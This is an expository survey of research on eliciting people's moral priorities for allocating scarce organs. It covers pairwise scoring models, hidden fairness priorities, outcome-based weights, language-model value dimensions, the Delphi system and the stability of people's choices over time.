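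The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers exactly. A 70 percent chance of choosing the younger patient corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, and the model treats the other 30 percent of answers as noise. If a hospital then gives each kidney to the patient with the higher score, the younger patient in every one of these pairs will get the kidney.

A second respondent might think the younger patient should always be chosen, but pick the older one by mistake 30 percent of the time. Their totals would be the same as the first respondent's. A hospital could satisfy the first respondent by drawing lots with 70–30 odds, but the second would consider the result wrong in three cases out of ten. The hospital couldn't tell from the totals which respondent it was dealing with.

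When patients also differ in other ways, the rule will sometimes choose the older one. At 0.10 points per life-year, an older patient would have to gain over 8.5 more years than a younger one to overcome a penalty of 0.85. How often that happens depends on who is on the waiting list, so older patients might end up with far more or far less than 30 percent. A designer could adjust the age penalty until the rule met this target, but only if someone had asked about the target.

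### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si describe a person as having several *priorities*, each of which ranks whole decision rules from best to worst. A decision rule here means a choice for every case that could arise. One priority might favour rules that produce more life-years, and another might favour rules that give older patients close to 30 percent of kidneys. Priority *j* assigns each rule *F* a value *u*ⱼ(*F*) and has a weight ωⱼ. The weights add up to 1, and the rule's overall value is

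U(*F*) = ω₁*u*₁(*F*) + ω₂*u*₂(*F*) + …

This resembles the weighted sums in earlier sections, but it adds up properties of a whole rule instead of features of one patient.

To answer a question about a single pair, the person has to get from rankings of rules to a choice between two patients. In the model, they hold fixed what the rule does in all other cases and calculate

gap = *u*ⱼ(the rule with A chosen here) − *u*ⱼ(the same rule with B chosen here)

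They repeat this for every way the rule could handle the other cases, combine the gaps (by averaging, for example), and then weigh the priorities against each other. Nobody could literally do this, but it represents someone who is asked about one case and has no idea what the rest of the rule will be.

A priority is *perfectly separable* if the gap is the same however the rule decides the other cases. Maximising life-years is an example, since choosing a patient who would gain twenty years over one who would gain ten adds ten years regardless of who gets the other kidneys. A priority is *inseparable* if the gap can favour either patient, depending on the other cases. The 30 percent target is inseparable because it favours the older patient when older patients are getting too few kidneys and the younger patient when older patients are getting too many. The extreme case is a *perfectly inseparable*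 priority, where the gap is always the same size but favours A under exactly half of the possible rules and B under the other half.

Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar scoring models are equivalent to a special case of their model, in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided. A researcher who fits Bradley-Terry scores therefore assumes, usually without meaning to, that respondents' priorities are all separable.

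### Priorities that leave no trace

Three common ideas of fairness can be inseparable:

- *Egalitarianism*: nobody should get too little in the long run.
- *Proportionality*: each group should get a particular share of the benefits.
- *Equal treatment*: the rule should treat people alike if they differ only in a protected trait, such as ethnicity.

Flanigan and Si have a fairly general result for egalitarianism, which is inseparable at every pairwise question if there are at least three recipients, every possible pairing can come up, and people benefit only from what they themselves receive. They also construct small examples for each of the three priorities in which it is perfectly inseparable. The examples prove that this can happen but not that it is typical.

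The smallest example has two patients, A and B, who both need a scarce drug, and two doses of it. An egalitarian wants each patient to get one dose, so the first should go to whichever patient will not get the second. Egalitarianism therefore gives no guidance about the first dose alone. Proportionality works the same way if the target is an even split. In the example for equal treatment, two patients differ only in a protected trait, and each competes with the same third patient in a separate case. Equal treatment requires that both win or both lose, so it favours neither side in one case until the other is settled.

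Flanigan and Si prove that researchers cannot detect a perfectly inseparable priority from pairwise choices. Removing the priority changes, at most, how consistent the person's answers seem, and researchers don't know in advance how consistent anyone is. Even with unlimited answers, they could not tell whether the priority has no weight or nearly all the weight.

For example, suppose someone puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring family, and A is their cousin. Equality gives them no reason to prefer either patient for either dose, so they lean towards A both times. A researcher would conclude that they care only about family and give both doses to A. By the person's own weights, giving both doses to A is worth 0.10, while giving each patient one dose is worth 0.95.

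Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but misleadingly. Suppose someone wants A to get 55 percent of the doses and B 45, and measures how bad a rule is by adding the squared differences between each patient's share and their target.

| First dose | Second dose | A's share | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | −0.405 |
| A | B | 50% | −0.005 |
| B | A | 50% | −0.005 |
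| B | B | 0% | −0.605 |

If the other dose goes to B, giving this one to A improves the result by 0.60. If the other dose goes to A, giving this one to B improves it by 0.40. On average the person therefore leans towards A, and the same is true for the other dose. A standard fitting method will then produce a rule that gives both doses to A, even though the person wanted a nearly even split.

These results depend on the model's assumption that people give equal consideration to every way the rest of the rule might work, which real respondents may not do. Someone who believes that hospitals already neglect older patients might choose the older patient more often, and their concern about shares would then show up in the data. But a scoring model would treat that concern as a preference for older patients in every case, and would keep favouring them after the imbalance had disappeared.

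### Whether people care about shares

The theorems matter mainly if people care about the overall distribution as well as individual cases, and surveys on organs suggest that many do. In *Distributing scarce livers*, Ubel and Loewenstein (1996) asked members of the public in the United States to distribute livers among patients with different chances of benefiting. People placed a very high value on giving everyone a chance, even if this significantly reduced the chance that the livers would save lives. *One and done?* describes an American survey in which respondents preferred to give livers to patients with better prospects, yet fewer than one in five would give none to patients who needed a second transplant. A rule that chose the patient with better prospects in every pair could easily leave patients who needed a second transplant with no livers, an outcome most respondents rejected.

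The way researchers ask about groups can also make people care about each group's share. In *Grouping Promotes Equality* (2015), Colby, DeWitt and Chapman asked 470 online participants to allocate six kidneys among twelve patients, six with a high chance of a successful transplant and six with a low chance. Of those who decided patient by patient, 64 percent gave every kidney to the high-chance patients, compared with 47 percent of those who entered a number of kidneys for each group.

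One explanation is that deciding patient by patient hides a real concern for the low-chance group. Another, which Colby and colleagues conclude from later experiments, is that people overuse a habit of dividing things equally. In these experiments, everyone decided patient by patient, but some participants saw a single set of patients while others saw the same patients split into two labelled groups. People spread the kidneys more evenly when there were two groups, even if the labels were just hospital names or birth months. Hardly anyone would say on reflection that people born in a certain month deserve their own share of kidneys. Asking about whole groups can bring out priorities that pairwise questions miss, but the answers depend partly on how the researcher divides people into groups.

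### Comparing the results of policies

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking which patient should come first, which they call *decision-level* elicitation, confuses the means of an allocation system with its ends. In a related example, participants in the exercises behind the American lung score had to say which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, was more important if all else was equal. To answer well, they would have to guess how a weight on distance would affect who lives and who dies.

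In *outcome-level* elicitation, people choose which overall results they prefer, and a computer finds a policy that achieves them. Participants in the COVID-19 survey in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* also compared results, but the recommended policy could only be one of 25 ready-made ones. Zilberstein and colleagues instead estimate weights on the results themselves. These weights can guide the search for a new policy and remain usable when the organ supply or the waiting list changes.

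The researchers applied this to heart transplants. Each question compared two hypothetical systems on six outcomes, showing the rates and yearly totals for each system and the differences between the two systems. In one question, Option B would lead to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than Option A and 2,447 more life-years gained. But there would be 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing, and patients from disadvantaged communities would receive 55 fewer transplants.

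The algorithm described earlier selected the questions, and participants could answer "too close to call". The 26 people who finished the study answered about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers scaled every outcome from 0 to 1 and fitted weights for each person that add up to 1. They then averaged the weights across people, which is only one way to combine their views.

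| Outcome | What it measures | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | Extra years compared with staying on the waiting list | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Waiting-list survival | Share of patients without a transplant who survive a year after listing | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate | Share of patients who get a heart within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | Share of patients with blood type O or many antibodies who get a heart | 0.10 | 0.16 |
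| Rate for disadvantaged communities | Share of patients from economically distressed areas who get a heart | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance | Average miles each heart travels (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since weights can't be negative, a few participants must have put far more than 0.10 on this outcome while many put very little.

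On each participant's ten random test questions, the weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers exactly, or 80.0 percent excluding the twelve "too close to call" answers. Accuracy rises to 91.2 percent if predictions that favour the wrong option by no more than 0.1 points also count as correct. That standard is lenient, because the model cannot be marked wrong on close questions. The 75.8 percent figure is lower than the roughly 90 percent that linear models achieved on kidney choices, but those models had far more answers from each person and fewer features to weigh.

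Thirteen participants had also explained some of their answers in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations and had them predict the ten test answers. The best model was right 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for the linear weights on the same people. Giving the models the weights as well raised the best result to 79.2 percent. Another version used the weights for clear cases and a language model for close ones, and reached at most 77.7 percent.

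The written explanations therefore did not help the language models beat a weighted sum. But the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is only four of the 130 test answers, too few to show that the weights are better. Two of the three models were also small (a "mini" version of GPT-5.4 and a Mistral model with seven billion parameters), so a stronger model might do better.

### The optimised heart policy

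Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design an allocation policy. They took American transplant records from January to March 2019 and calculated the best possible allocation, using information about which donors and patients would arrive later. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that information. They tested this policy in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. For comparison, they ran the existing American policy and a "greedy" one that gives each heart to the patient who is expected to gain the most life-years.

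| Outcome | Existing policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
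| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted score, relative to the optimum | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The optimised policy did better than the existing one on every measure except distance, since hearts travelled about 20 percent farther. The largest difference was in life-years, which are estimated with statistical models because nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the new heart.

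Most of the improvement was possible without asking anyone about their values. The greedy policy ignores the elicited weights and still reached 92 percent, so the weights added only three points. The weights mainly helped disadvantaged patients. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised one raised the transplant rate by more than five percentage points for disadvantaged communities and by more than three for biologically disadvantaged patients, but lost about a tenth of a life-year per donor.

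Waiting-list survival had the second-largest weight but hardly affected the comparison, because the four allocations differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. In the sample question described above, the two options differed by nearly 14 points. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately let the options go beyond what current policies can achieve, so that the weights would still apply if conditions changed. But participants may then spend much of their effort on trade-offs that no real policy offers.

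The 95 percent figure measures how well the optimisation worked, and can't show whether the weights are right, because the weights also define the optimum. If the participants had cared only about distance, the hindsight optimum would be the allocation with the shortest journeys, and a policy trained to imitate it might also score 95 percent. The existing policy would then beat the one in the table, because hearts travel 610 miles under it instead of 731. The existing policy's 66 percent likewise shows only that it does poorly by these 26 people's average weights. A better test of the weights would be to show people each policy's predicted results, without naming the policy, and ask which they prefer. The COVID-19 survey did something similar with its final two recommendations.

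### What the totals leave out

Outcome questions are abstract. Participants in the heart study compared two columns of rates and totals dozens of times without reading about any individual patient. Another 22 people quit the survey after about eight questions on average, though the difficulty may not have been the reason. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 who finished had doctorates. The group's size doesn't make it representative of patients, surgeons or the public, though Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large American heart transplant centres.

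The results also depend on which outcomes the researchers include. Zilberstein and colleagues chose their six with help from clinical experts, and none of them concerns age. The person who wants older patients to get 30 percent of organs could not have expressed this preference. Adding older patients' share as a seventh outcome would not be enough, because a linear model assumes that more of each outcome is always better, or always worse. With a positive weight, the optimiser would keep raising the share past 30 percent as long as the other outcomes did not worsen too much. Representing a 30 percent target requires a formula that peaks there, such as −(share − 0.30)².

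A good reason to keep the formula simple is that it might then be practical to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's preferences can take any form in which more is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. A formula with one or two targets would be far less flexible.

Totals can also hide unfairness to individuals. Suppose two heart patients are medically identical, live in the same area and differ only in ethnicity, and a policy always picks the one from the majority group. Reversing that choice would leave all six outcomes in the study unchanged, so no question about those outcomes could reveal the problem. A policy could also raise the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by choosing only their healthiest members. Questions about individual patients expose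 such cases better. They also suit people who care about how the system makes its decisions, such as someone who thinks the patient who has waited longest has a claim to the next heart, regardless of the effect on totals.

Flanigan and Si suggest *priority-aware learning*, which would begin by asking people to describe in their own words how the rule should and should not behave. Researchers would turn each stated priority into a formula and use the person's pairwise choices to estimate the weights. They could also ask people to explain their choices, which might reveal further priorities. In the 55–45 example, with the target included in the model, researchers could interpret the lean towards A correctly. Perfectly inseparable priorities would still require other kinds of questions, perhaps about whole policies.

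The best way to elicit these priorities is still an open question, and translating them into formulas could be difficult. A respondent who writes that older patients should get "a fair share" might mean 30 percent of kidneys, a share proportional to their numbers on the waiting list, or just a guaranteed minimum, and each leads to a different rule.

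## From listed features to dilemmas in ordinary language

Turning a respondent's words into a formula is hard, and the same difficulty arises when researchers describe the cases in ordinary language. Suppose a kidney survey replaces its table of features with two paragraphs. Ruth is 52, runs a bakery and looks after her grandson while her daughter works nights. Owen is 34, drives a lorry and missed several dialysis sessions last year because he couldn't get time off. The transplant would give Ruth about ten more years and Owen about twenty.

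A respondent who chooses Ruth may be thinking of the grandson, the missed sessions or the bakery's employees, or may just like her more. To describe the case in a table, the researcher would have had to decide beforehand whether the grandson counts as a dependent. Paragraphs leave that undecided, and without a list of features the researcher can't vary each one independently to see which mattered.

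A neural network can turn a passage into a *text embedding*, a long list of numbers that a computer can work with. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In principle, a researcher could treat each number as a feature and fit a Bradley-Terry weight to it, but the embeddings in *From Weights to Words* contain 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices from one person are far too few to determine that many weights. The individual numbers also don't stand for anything recognisable, such as dependents.

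Chatbot developers make up for the shortage of data by pooling many people's comparisons to train a *reward model*, the neural network that scores replies. The score doesn't show why one reply beat another, and it reflects the preferences of the pooled respondents rather than those of any one person. People are much better at guessing the reasons for a choice. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume that small classes mattered more than Brown's coming earlier in the alphabet. A standard model fitted to embeddings lacks this common sense and treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

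### Ten named dimensions

*From Weights to Words* uses a language model to supply the common sense. The method has five steps, shown here with the settings for moral dilemmas:

1. A program selects 100 pairs of actions, some similar and some very different.
2. For each pair, a language model suggests five reasons someone might choose the first action and five for the second. The reasons have to be general enough to apply to other pairs.
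3. The language model groups the resulting 1,000 or so reasons into about fifty themes, and condenses the themes into named dimensions such as "privacy".
4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of actions and picks the one that has more of the quality. It does this twice, with the order reversed, and the program discards inconsistent answers. A Bradley-Terry model turns the rest into a score for each action.
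5. A regression finds a *direction* in embedding space for each dimension, which is a set of 4,096 coefficients that estimates an action's score from its embedding. The program can then score new actions directly from their text.

A person's choices now have to determine only ten weights. Suppose someone can ask a friend to repay a loan either in front of other people or in a private message. The message scores 2 units higher on privacy and 1 unit lower on efficiency. If the person's weights are 0.5 for privacy and 0.3 for efficiency, the message's total weighted score is higher by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 points, so the person would choose it about 67 percent of the time.

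The method also lets people correct the program's guesses. After each choice, it displays the three dimensions on which the two actions differ most, with statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group of participants could confirm or remove each statement, while another could change it to any of five levels, from "downplay" to "prioritize". The program averages these responses into a stated value for each dimension, and then finds the weights that minimise

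−log-likelihood + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + (μ/2) × (sum of squared gaps between weights and stated values)

A larger μ makes the program rely more on what people said about their values and less on what they chose.

In the moral-dilemma experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 20. They compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in embedding space. They also compared the named dimensions with and without feedback in the two groups that gave it. The table gives the gains in accuracy in percentage points, first with λ and μ tuned on other participants' data and then with the settings the program used during the experiment.

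| What was added | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, as run | Films, tuned | Films, as run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Confirming or removing statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7* | +0.1* |
| Choosing among five levels | +2.3 | +1.1* | +2.6 | +0.5* |

(* Not statistically significant.)

The named dimensions convincingly outperformed random directions, but those are a weak baseline. A stronger baseline is the ten unnamed directions along which the actions vary most. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so using readable names did not reduce accuracy. The benefit of feedback is less certain because it depends heavily on the settings.

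Twenty choices may also be too few for good predictions, even if the method's assumptions about how people choose are correct. The researchers simulated people who chose according to weights on the ten dimensions, with some randomness. From 20 choices about dilemmas, the program predicted the simulated people's other choices correctly only 56 to 59 percent of the time, or about 62 percent with feedback.

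Participants also judged two summaries of their own values, one of which used their feedback. In the film study, people who had confirmed or removed statements clearly preferred that summary, although their feedback had not improved the predictions. They may simply have recognised what they had just told the program. Someone's approval of a description of their values is therefore weak evidence that the description predicts their choices.

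The dimensions are open to question. The ten are privacy, efficiency, moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and a preference for structure. None is specifically about harm or fairness. The program kept the dimensions along which the actions varied most, which need not be the ones that matter most morally. "Moral integrity" is also nearly circular when the question is which action is "more ethical or understandable". In the kidney-exchange study, Freedman and colleagues polled people about which features to use. Here a language model proposed the features and rated how much of each an action had, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases may carry over.

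### Delphi

An earlier and much larger project didn't use features or individual weights. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained to read a short description of an action and give a moral verdict. It rated "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

Delphi's 1.7 million training examples form a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines several older sets of crowdsourced judgments. People made fewer separate judgments than that, because the researchers generated many examples by rewriting others. For instance, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make a second, false statement that doing so is rude.

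Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of examples it had not seen. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, matched 79.5 percent. In 259 situations written to test how Delphi handles added context, its verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's when the researchers added a detail, though the size of the shift matched only 74.5 percent of the time.

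The public demo, which received more than four million queries, exposed stranger behaviour. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, spending $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Users also got racist and sexist answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

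Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Its output disagreed with 1.3 percent of them overall, but with roughly 6 percent of those about rich, poor and other socioeconomic groups. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced the overall rate of disagreement to 0.2 percent. Delphi may therefore have processed some of the original statements as claims about how the world is.

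Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to Delphi's premises as well as its errors. The training data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example, drinking soy milk with a soy allergy came out as "bad", which is health advice. More fundamentally, they argued that people work out their ethics through debate and dissent, and that averaging opinions at one moment can't replace that process. Delphi's creators described it as a model of what people think, but Talat and colleagues replied that issuing moral verdicts also amounts to telling people what they ought to do.

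Delphi had fairly clearly learned the opinions of the crowdworkers, who were probably disproportionately young and liberal. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi adapted versions of standard psychological questionnaires. It ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, much as young, liberal Americans do.

In their 2025 assessment, Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. They roughly halved its errors on the human-rights statements by retraining it with people's corrections to its demo answers. They also built a version that adds explicit moral rules. They still maintain that language models need explicit moral teaching.

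*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* casts doubt on that last claim. Its method searches for a set of mutually consistent verdicts, each of which a language model can easily predict from the others. Without any human labels, four open models reached at least 81 percent accuracy on a sample of 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank. This isn't directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8 percent on a broader test, but it suggests that language models already learn much of everyday moral consensus from ordinary text. Neither result shows how much weight a particular person gives to any consideration.

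### Same verdict, different reasons

Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. As Fraser and colleagues point out, that ranking reveals little about Delphi's principles. A utilitarian would agree with the ranking, but so would someone who thinks both acts are wrong and the second is worse.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on both verdicts and reasons, using 500 short moral scenarios from an existing benchmark. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, and for 300 of the scenarios they also chose reasons from fixed lists. Seven language models did the same. The three strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time.

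The people and the models differed more in their reasons. In one scenario, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the 100 scenarios about duties and excuses, the people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent of the time), while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

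A difference like this could matter in a new case, such as one where the driver says the car is borrowed. Someone who thinks ownership has nothing to do with tolls will reject this excuse too. A system that rejected the first excuse only because it mentioned a theft would have no basis for rejecting the second.

This evidence is limited because people also often disagreed with one another about reasons. When they chose moral principles to explain everyday wrongs, the average overlap on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Much of the mismatch between models and people therefore reflects ordinary disagreement among people. The models' consistent lean towards certain reasons is stronger evidence of a difference. A model's stated reasons also may not explain what produced its verdict.

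### Language models as kidney allocators

Instead of fitting weights, a hospital could ask a language model to read the patients' descriptions and choose between them. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this by giving nine language models, all now outdated, questions about who should get a kidney that people had answered in earlier studies.

When two patients differed in only one feature, the models usually agreed with the majority of people about age and drinking. They agreed less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer of them. The models and people also differed when features conflicted. On Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles, people generally put age before drinking, but many models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes preferred an older one who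 was healthier and drank less. On the contested cases from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, most models often chose the patient the majority of people had rejected.

The models' answers also reflected little of the disagreement among people. In one set of 14 questions, about 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent for each model. The models rarely chose a coin flip when it was available, and rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

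Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 participants in McElfresh and colleagues' study, then tested the models on the same people's other ten choices. Fine-tuning raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent, but a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78 percent. When the data included coin flips, the fine-tuned models learned to flip coins too, but mostly on questions where people had not. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had flipped.

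For patients described by three numbers, a language model was no more accurate than a much simpler method. In the heart study, language models given participants' explanations also predicted no better than a weighted sum. A language model's advantage should appear with cases like Ruth and Owen's, which a decision tree can't process, but neither study used such cases.

### Do the weights carry over?

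None of the studies described so far tests whether weights learned from tables of patients would still predict the same person's judgments about full case histories. *From Weights to Words* fitted and tested its weights on the same kind of dilemma and did not examine whether its dimensions work in other domains.

The closest evidence comes from Delphi. Jiang and colleagues trained one version only on simple phrases such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included longer ones such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second version was more accurate (89.7 percent, compared with 87.1 percent) with only a seventh as much training data. Simple examples were useful, but examples with context were much more useful. Even the longer phrases are far simpler than a case history, though, and the test measured agreement with crowdworkers' labels, not with one person's trade-offs.

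There are also reasons for doubt. Dickerson and colleagues' language models usually agreed with people when one feature varied but often disagreed when several did, so success on simple cases doesn't guarantee success on harder ones. This is only an analogy, because those models had not learned their priorities from the people they were compared with. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. A richer presentation may therefore change the judgment itself, in which case the weights would be wrong even if the text were read perfectly.

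A direct test could use the same participants for both formats. Each person would answer about sixty kidney questions in table form, which would provide their weights, and would also choose between new patients described in paragraphs. Some paragraphs would contain exactly the facts a table would, while others would add details the tables had left out, such as Owen's missed dialysis sessions. Half the participants would start with the paragraphs, so that practice and fatigue affected both formats equally.

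Trained readers should record each patient's features from the paragraphs, at least at first. If a language model did this, a wrong prediction might mean only that it had misread the text.

High accuracy would not be enough to show that a person's weights carry over from tables to paragraphs. If 80 percent of people choose the same patient in every pair, a rule that always follows the majority will be right 80 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. The test therefore needs plenty of pairs in which the participant's own weights and the group's average weights predict different choices. The researchers should also fit a second set of weights to some of each person's paragraph answers, using about as many questions as they used for the tables, and compare how well the two sets predict the person's remaining paragraph answers. If the weights from the tables predicted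 those answers about as well, that would be good evidence of transfer.

If they did worse even on paragraphs that gave the same facts as a table, the format would be changing how people weigh those facts, and researchers would need to collect judgments on realistic descriptions. If they failed only when the paragraphs added details, a longer list of features might solve the problem.

Participants should see some of the written dilemmas twice, to show how accurately any set of weights could predict their choices. Someone who departs from their usual answer 10 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers to 18 percent of repeated questions. Even perfect weights would then predict only 90 percent of that person's choices.

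## How moral preferences shift over time and context

Someone deciding who should receive a kidney may choose the patient with two dependents on Monday and the patient with more life-years on Thursday, without having learned anything new. Researchers usually can't detect such changes because they ask each survey question once, then treat the fitted weights as the respondent's settled view. To find out how often choices change, researchers invite the same people back several times and mix in cases they have already answered.

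### Measuring instability

*Response instability* means giving different answers to the same case on different occasions. Researchers find which patient a person chose more often and calculate

response stability = (times the person chose that patient) / (times the person saw the case)

Response instability is 1 minus response stability. If a respondent sees a case ten times and picks Patient A eight times, their stability is 80 percent and their instability is 20 percent. Two of their answers chosen at random would differ more often than that, 36 percent of the time, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs contain one A and one B. Even a respondent who flipped a coin every time would average about 62 percent stability over ten showings, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance.

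*Model instability* means disagreement between the weighting rules fitted to one person's answers from different sessions. Researchers fit a rule to each session, apply both rules to thousands of random pairs of patients, and calculate

model stability = (share of pairs on which the rules agree − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Chance agreement is about 50 percent when choosing between two patients. An earlier example compared two rules, one valuing a dependent at four life-years and the other at six. The rules disagreed on about 4 percent of pairs, so their model stability would be (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92. If a person went only by dependents in one session and only by life-years in the next, the two rules would agree about half the time, and model stability would be close to zero.

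Response instability doesn't show that a person's weights have changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with fixed weights picks the better-scoring patient only 62 percent of the time when the scores are 0.5 apart, so their answer will often change when the case is repeated. Model instability is better evidence of change, but randomness in the answers raises it too, because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of a person's weights.

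### The first kidney studies

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 82 recruits, and offered everyone ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers repeatedly swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed data from the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

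In the second study, answers to the three uncontroversial cases were at least 99 percent stable on average, compared with 86 to 88 percent for the three controversial cases. At those rates, two answers from the same person to a controversial case would differ roughly a fifth of the time. In the first study, only one case really divided people, and answers to it were about 90 percent stable.

One of the controversial cases was the near-even choice described at the start of the report, in which 53 percent of answers favoured the patient with an elderly dependent. The average participant gave their usual answer to it 86 percent of the time, so the split came mostly from disagreement between participants. Individuals varied widely in how consistent they were. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated case, and a few chose each patient about equally often in some controversial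 cases.

The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the two patients' scores were under the participant's own fitted weights. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive, because one uncontroversial case had as many as the controversial ones. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either. In the near-even case, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. Participants in the second study also had to confirm every choice, and they went back to correct fewer than 2 percent of their answers to repeated cases.

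Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of all possible pairs, compared with about 74 percent for models of different people. For a simulated person who applied one set of rules without error, the figure was 88 percent. The researchers take the gap between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that real people change how they decide. But a real person with fixed weights who made occasional mistakes would also score below 88 percent.

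The six-point gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is surprisingly small, but it probably understates the difference. The comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within each person used models based on one session each. Less data makes models less precise, which lowers the agreement between them.

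### A larger study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. They offered participants five sessions, taken about two days apart on average. Patients had eight features: child dependents, life-years gained, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the 60 pairs appeared twice in every session.

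Two of the repeated cases involved few trade-offs. In one, Patient A would gain five more years of life but was worse on all seven other features. In two more cases, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. In one of these, Patient A had waited two years longer, could work ten more hours a week, had no past crimes and was a normal weight. Patient B was underweight and had two past crimes, but had two more dependents, would gain five more years, didn't drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

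The 404 people with at least three valid sessions departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the case. Their answers were most stable when there were few trade-offs. The range includes the figures for the controversial cases in the second earlier study, so the basic finding holds in a much larger sample.

Stability was lower when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and slightly lower when the person took longer to answer. It was also lower for people who used more features. Keswani and colleagues measured this with

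entropy = −sum over features of (share of influence × ln(share of influence))

which is 0 for someone who uses one feature, 0.69 for someone who uses two equally and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. In their regression, someone who used two features equally would be about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who used one.

Some of these links may come from how they were measured. Erratic answers shrink the fitted weights, which makes every case look difficult. They also produce small accidental weights on features the person ignores, so the person seems to use more features than they do. Boerstler and colleagues reduced the first problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and close scores still went with unstable answers. The link with the number of features is less certain.

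Rules fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between time gap and agreement. Random mistakes should lower agreement equally whether two sessions are two days apart or eight, so the decline suggests that some people's preferences changed. But the correlation is weak, which suggests that most of the instability did not come from steady changes in people's views.

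### Different patterns of change

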